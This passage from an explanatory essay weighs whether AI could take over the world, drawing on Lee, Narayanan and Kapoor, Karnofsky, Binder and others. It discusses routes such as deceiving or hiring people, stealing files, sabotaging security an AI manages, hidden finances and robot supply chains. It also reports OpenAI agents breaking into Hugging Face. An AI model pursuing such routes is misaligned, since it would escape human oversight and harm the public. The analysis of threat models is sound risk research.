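Understanding AI also describes a modern person who travels back 100,000 years and meets a tribe of Neanderthals. Even a weapons expert would probably starve or be killed before making a gun, because making one requires mines, furnaces and people who know how to run them. Lee concludes that humans became powerful mainly by forming large societies of specialists. He quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who notes that industry needs equipment from oil refineries to electron microscopes, and that every tool depends on others.

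An AI system would have an advantage over the time traveller because the mines and factories already exist and many of them take orders. It could buy a finished product without recreating the chain of tools needed to make it. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for an AI system that tries to get something nobody sells, or tries to keep going after its suppliers stop cooperating.

*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023) also argues that much valuable knowledge isn't public. For example, weapons manufacturers are unlikely to teach a rogue AI what they know about making weapons. The article borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. An AI system could get some of this knowledge by hiring or deceiving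 the people who have it, or by stealing files, though the files wouldn't contain what the staff have never written down.

### Limits outside the AI system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share Lee's conclusion but base it on a theory of how technology spreads. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. Deployment requires companies to build products, staff to learn to use them, and organisations and laws to change. At each stage, people can decide what an AI system may do.

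*AI as Normal Technology* concludes that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model still needs a bank to open an account or a regulator to approve a factory. The paper also argues that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem especially hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, summarises the paper's prediction that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work.

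This account fits a business that adopts AI carefully, but it is less reassuring when an operator wants to cause harm or when companies give agents more authority because their competitors do. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that many limits "are (and should be)" external is partly advice, which people may not follow.

They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The petition experiments described earlier don't settle this, since signing a petition does the signer almost no harm. Even if the prediction is right, an AI system only as persuasive as a skilled fraudster could talk to far more people at once than the fraudster could.

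### Does thinking faster get physical work done faster?

Copies of a model can multiply much faster than the people and machines that carry out their plans. Suppose a project takes 60 days of desk work and 40 days of physical work. If AI does the desk work 100 times as fast, the project takes

60 ÷ 100 + 40 = 40.6 days

The project is about two and a half times as fast, not 100 times. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it would take 40 days.

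Lee believes that new technology needs a great deal of physical trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a light bulb filament. At one test a day, the search would have taken more than four years. When Lee asked Bostrom about this in 2023, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that work without precise measurements, much as Lego bricks click into place. A designer who could rule out 99% of Edison's materials in advance would need only 16 tests.

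Much of the disagreement about speed is about how many tests intelligence can replace. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" in less than a week. Understanding AI finds a tension between this guess and their book's argument that nobody can predict the details of what evolution or AI training will produce. Lee suspects that living things are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict fully. The answer probably differs between fields. Good simulations already replace many tests of aircraft wings, but far fewer tests of drugs in people.

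An AI system could also run many tests at once. A hundred laboratories could try Edison's 1,600 materials in 16 days, but the system would have to pay all of them, and many more people would see part of the work. A reader of Lee's article similarly suggested that an AI could run millions of copies and pay or persuade people "to be its hands as needed." Lee replied on Understanding AI that his point was about physical experiments, such as those needed to design a rocket.

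Money would also limit how many people an AI system could hire. Paying 1,000 people $30 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost $240,000. A successful trading firm could afford that, and Karnofsky expects AI systems to make money through trading and research. But the AI agents that have run real shops lost money. An AI system could more easily pay for a large workforce if it already managed a rich company's budget.

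### How many people can keep a secret?

Secrecy gets harder as a project grows. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ for n helpers:

- With 10 helpers, it is about 90%.
- With 100, it is about 37%.
- With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000.

This supports Lee's doubts about large conspiracies and explains why Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise plans that need only a few helpers. Real helpers wouldn't act independently. If one became suspicious and told the others, many might come forward together. But the police could ignore a report, and most helpers might know nothing worth reporting.

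The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, shows that a large workforce can build something without understanding its purpose. Most of the people at its uranium plants didn't know what they were making. But the US government guarded the sites and asked newspapers not to write about them, which an AI system couldn't easily do. Even with these precautions, Soviet spies learned a great deal about the bomb.

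An AI system wouldn't need secrecy if people gave it power openly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, describes a range of possibilities in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* At one end, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory and takes everything for itself. Towards the other end, people give AI systems a great deal of power before any of them misbehaves. For example, an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily than an outsider.

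The difficulty of acting on the physical world matters most for an AI that has escaped. An AI that already manages factories, payrolls and power grids can act through them, because the organization using it has already connected it to them.

### Could people stop helping?

Computers need constant human support. Lee argues that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, along with any AI that relied on it. An AI system that killed most people would therefore destroy itself, unless it already had robots that could fix power lines and replace servers.

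Without this support, an AI would probably lose electricity long before half its processors failed, because power stations need fuel and storms bring down lines. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, mostly because of hardware. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the other interruptions. Even if a tenth of the remaining processors failed every year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six or seven years. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running longer than one that relied on the grid, but it couldn't make new chips.

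An AI system's dependence on people gives them power over it only if they recognise the danger and act together. A technician who refuses to repair a server can be replaced. A government could order a whole data centre to shut down, but hospitals and banks might rely on the same machines, and the owner would object to the cost. Switching off AI becomes more expensive as an economy relies on it more. Some people may also oppose a shutdown for emotional reasons, as the users who demanded GPT-4o's return showed.

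Lee argues that people wouldn't face a rogue AI alone. Rival companies would probably have models almost as good within months, and people could ask those models for help. He therefore thinks the right question is whether the best AI could outsmart people advised by the second-best. Against this objection, Karnofsky's argument depends on his third premise, that AI systems around the world, including the ones people rely on for help, would cooperate against humans.

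There is some evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but this happened online and doesn't show whether agents can affect the physical world. Models from different companies might have less reason to cooperate than copies of one model, though they could share weaknesses if their developers trained them in similar ways.

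### Three outcomes with different requirements

People often use "takeover" for outcomes that require very different levels of capability from an AI system. A system would need far less capability to cause a single serious harm than to keep lasting control of resources, and it would need the most to survive without human labour.

| Outcome | What it requires | What it doesn't require | Most doubtful premise |
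|---|---|---|---|
| A single serious harm | A workable plan, and access to a vulnerable system or to materials and a few helpers | Steady income, or the AI's own survival | Every check along the way fails |
| A lasting hold on resources | Income, people or companies that hold property for the AI, and authorities that don't intervene | Robots, or secrecy if people grant the power openly | Enough people keep cooperating for years |
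| Survival without human labour | Machines that can run and repair power plants, mines, chip factories and one another | Human cooperation, once the machines are in place | The machines exist before people intervene |

Lee's point about data centres does little to rule out a single serious harm, because it holds only if the AI system wants to keep running and plans carefully enough to realise that it needs people. A human operator who uses AI to cause harm may not care what happens to the model afterwards. Amodei also imagines an AI that wrongly concludes it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. Such a system could be dangerous even without a sensible plan for the future.

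The physical checks matter more, because an AI still needs somebody to supply the materials, fail to notice their purpose, or leave a machine exposed. Cyberattacks have interrupted water and electricity, but staff restored service fairly quickly in the cases described earlier. A disaster on the scale Bostrom feared would require a weapon that few people could build and that many defences failed to stop. Lee concedes that an AI might trick someone in an existing laboratory into making a virus. He doesn't know whether such a virus could kill everyone, but assumes for the sake of argument that it could.

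Many rich people and large companies have power without doing physical work. They keep it because courts protect their property and employees work for them expecting to be paid. To keep control of resources, an AI system would need people to hold property for it or an operator who gave it wide authority. The agents in Andon Labs' shops already had budgets and staff, but people at the company could take these away at any time.

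In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes the assumption behind a gradual takeover, which is that AI systems would gain power and resources more easily than people because they would be far more intelligent. Lee's wartime examples weaken that assumption, since Churchill and Roosevelt held the power rather than brilliant scientists such as Alan Turing and Enrico Fermi. However, AI systems that did most of a country's skilled work would be in a stronger position than a few scientists, because their employers would find them hard to replace.

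An AI could gain resources without gaining control over humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats these as separate steps and asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. An AI with a billion dollars would have more money than most people, but much less power than a government. To disempower people, it would have to control things they needed and couldn't take back, such as the armed forces or the food supply.

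The physical-interface barrier is highest for an AI trying to survive without human labour. Replacing a failed server is fairly simple, but making a new one requires chip factories, their suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers and transport between them. Every company in that chain employs people who fix unexpected problems. A hidden site with a few hundred robots couldn't come close to replacing this supply chain and its workers.

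An AI system that never reached this stage could keep running as long as people maintained its servers. They might do so willingly because the system was useful, or because they didn't know what else it was doing. It could therefore control resources for years while still depending on human labour.

### Industry with AI managers and human workers

An economy run by AI might at first rely on human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages of rapid industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and eventually very small machines build things to order. A summary of the paper estimates that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

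Output would have to grow by about 58% a year to reach ten times today's level in five years, or by about 115% a year to reach it in three. The world economy has recently grown by around 3% a year. Output would rise tenfold if, for example, AI made each worker two and a half times as productive, twice as many people did physical work, and better equipment doubled output again (2.5 × 2 × 2). Workers might wear headsets that showed them which part to fit next, so that someone with little training could do a skilled job.

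The estimate depends on AI being extremely good at engineering and management, and on people agreeing to work this way. Factories would also need enough materials and electricity. Mona's canned tomatoes and Luna's missed shifts show that the AI managers of 2026 were far from this level of skill, even in a café and a gift shop. Newer models would probably manage better, but a worker in a headset can still notice a wrong instruction or walk out.

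This stage weakens one part of Lee's argument. If companies and governments wanted the extra output, AI systems would come to direct a large workforce without inspiring loyalty or hiding anything. Workers would follow instructions because their employer paid them to. They could still strike or refuse, but each would understand less of what the whole enterprise was doing, and fewer human managers would remain who understood it.

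### How soon could robots lower the barrier?

General-purpose robots are still rare. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes the production of autonomous robots as "near zero today". The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most of these repeat a fixed set of movements in one place and couldn't leave the production line to repair a power cable.

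Prices are already low enough for production to grow quickly if the robots become useful. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. His estimate leaves out electricity and repairs and assumes the robot can do the whole job. Today's best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

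Binder used 2017 US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and its output went back into building more machines. He found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Forethought also estimates about one doubling a year for fully autonomous factories.

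For these estimates, Binder makes the very strong assumption that AI can do all the mental work people do and can control robots well enough to do physical work too. He writes that current systems are not close to this, and he doesn't know whether it will happen in 2030 or 2050. He assumes no new production technology, though a capable AI might find faster methods. He calculates that if a twentieth of the tasks still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it required more workers.

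Even then, the first robots would need human builders. If the number of robots doubled every year, growing from 10,000 to 10 million would take about ten years. But Binder expects annual production to reach tens of millions within a few years, because investors would divert existing factories to making robots and more people might take jobs in them. The barrier could therefore fall quickly, but a very large number of people would be helping, and they would know they were building robots.

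Thirty million robots working around the clock would provide about as many hours of work as 126 million people on 40-hour weeks. That is less than 4% of the world's workers, but it could be enough to run the most important power stations and factories if the robots had the right skills. In 2023, Lee expected that robots might do a large share of physical work in a few decades, which would leave plenty of time to change course. Binder's timetable would leave much less time once sufficiently capable AI arrived.

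Lee recommends that people stay in control of physical assets as automation spreads. Understanding AI suggests letting passengers override self-driving cars, keeping human operators in charge of military drones, and possibly limiting the number of self-driving cars if nobody can make them secure. These measures would also help against hackers and hostile governments, so they are worth having even if AI never seeks power. Binder doubts that countries could hold back automation for long, because any country that allowed it would become much richer and could produce more weapons than its rivals. A manual override is easier to keep under this pressure than a ban, because it costs little and lets the machine keep working.
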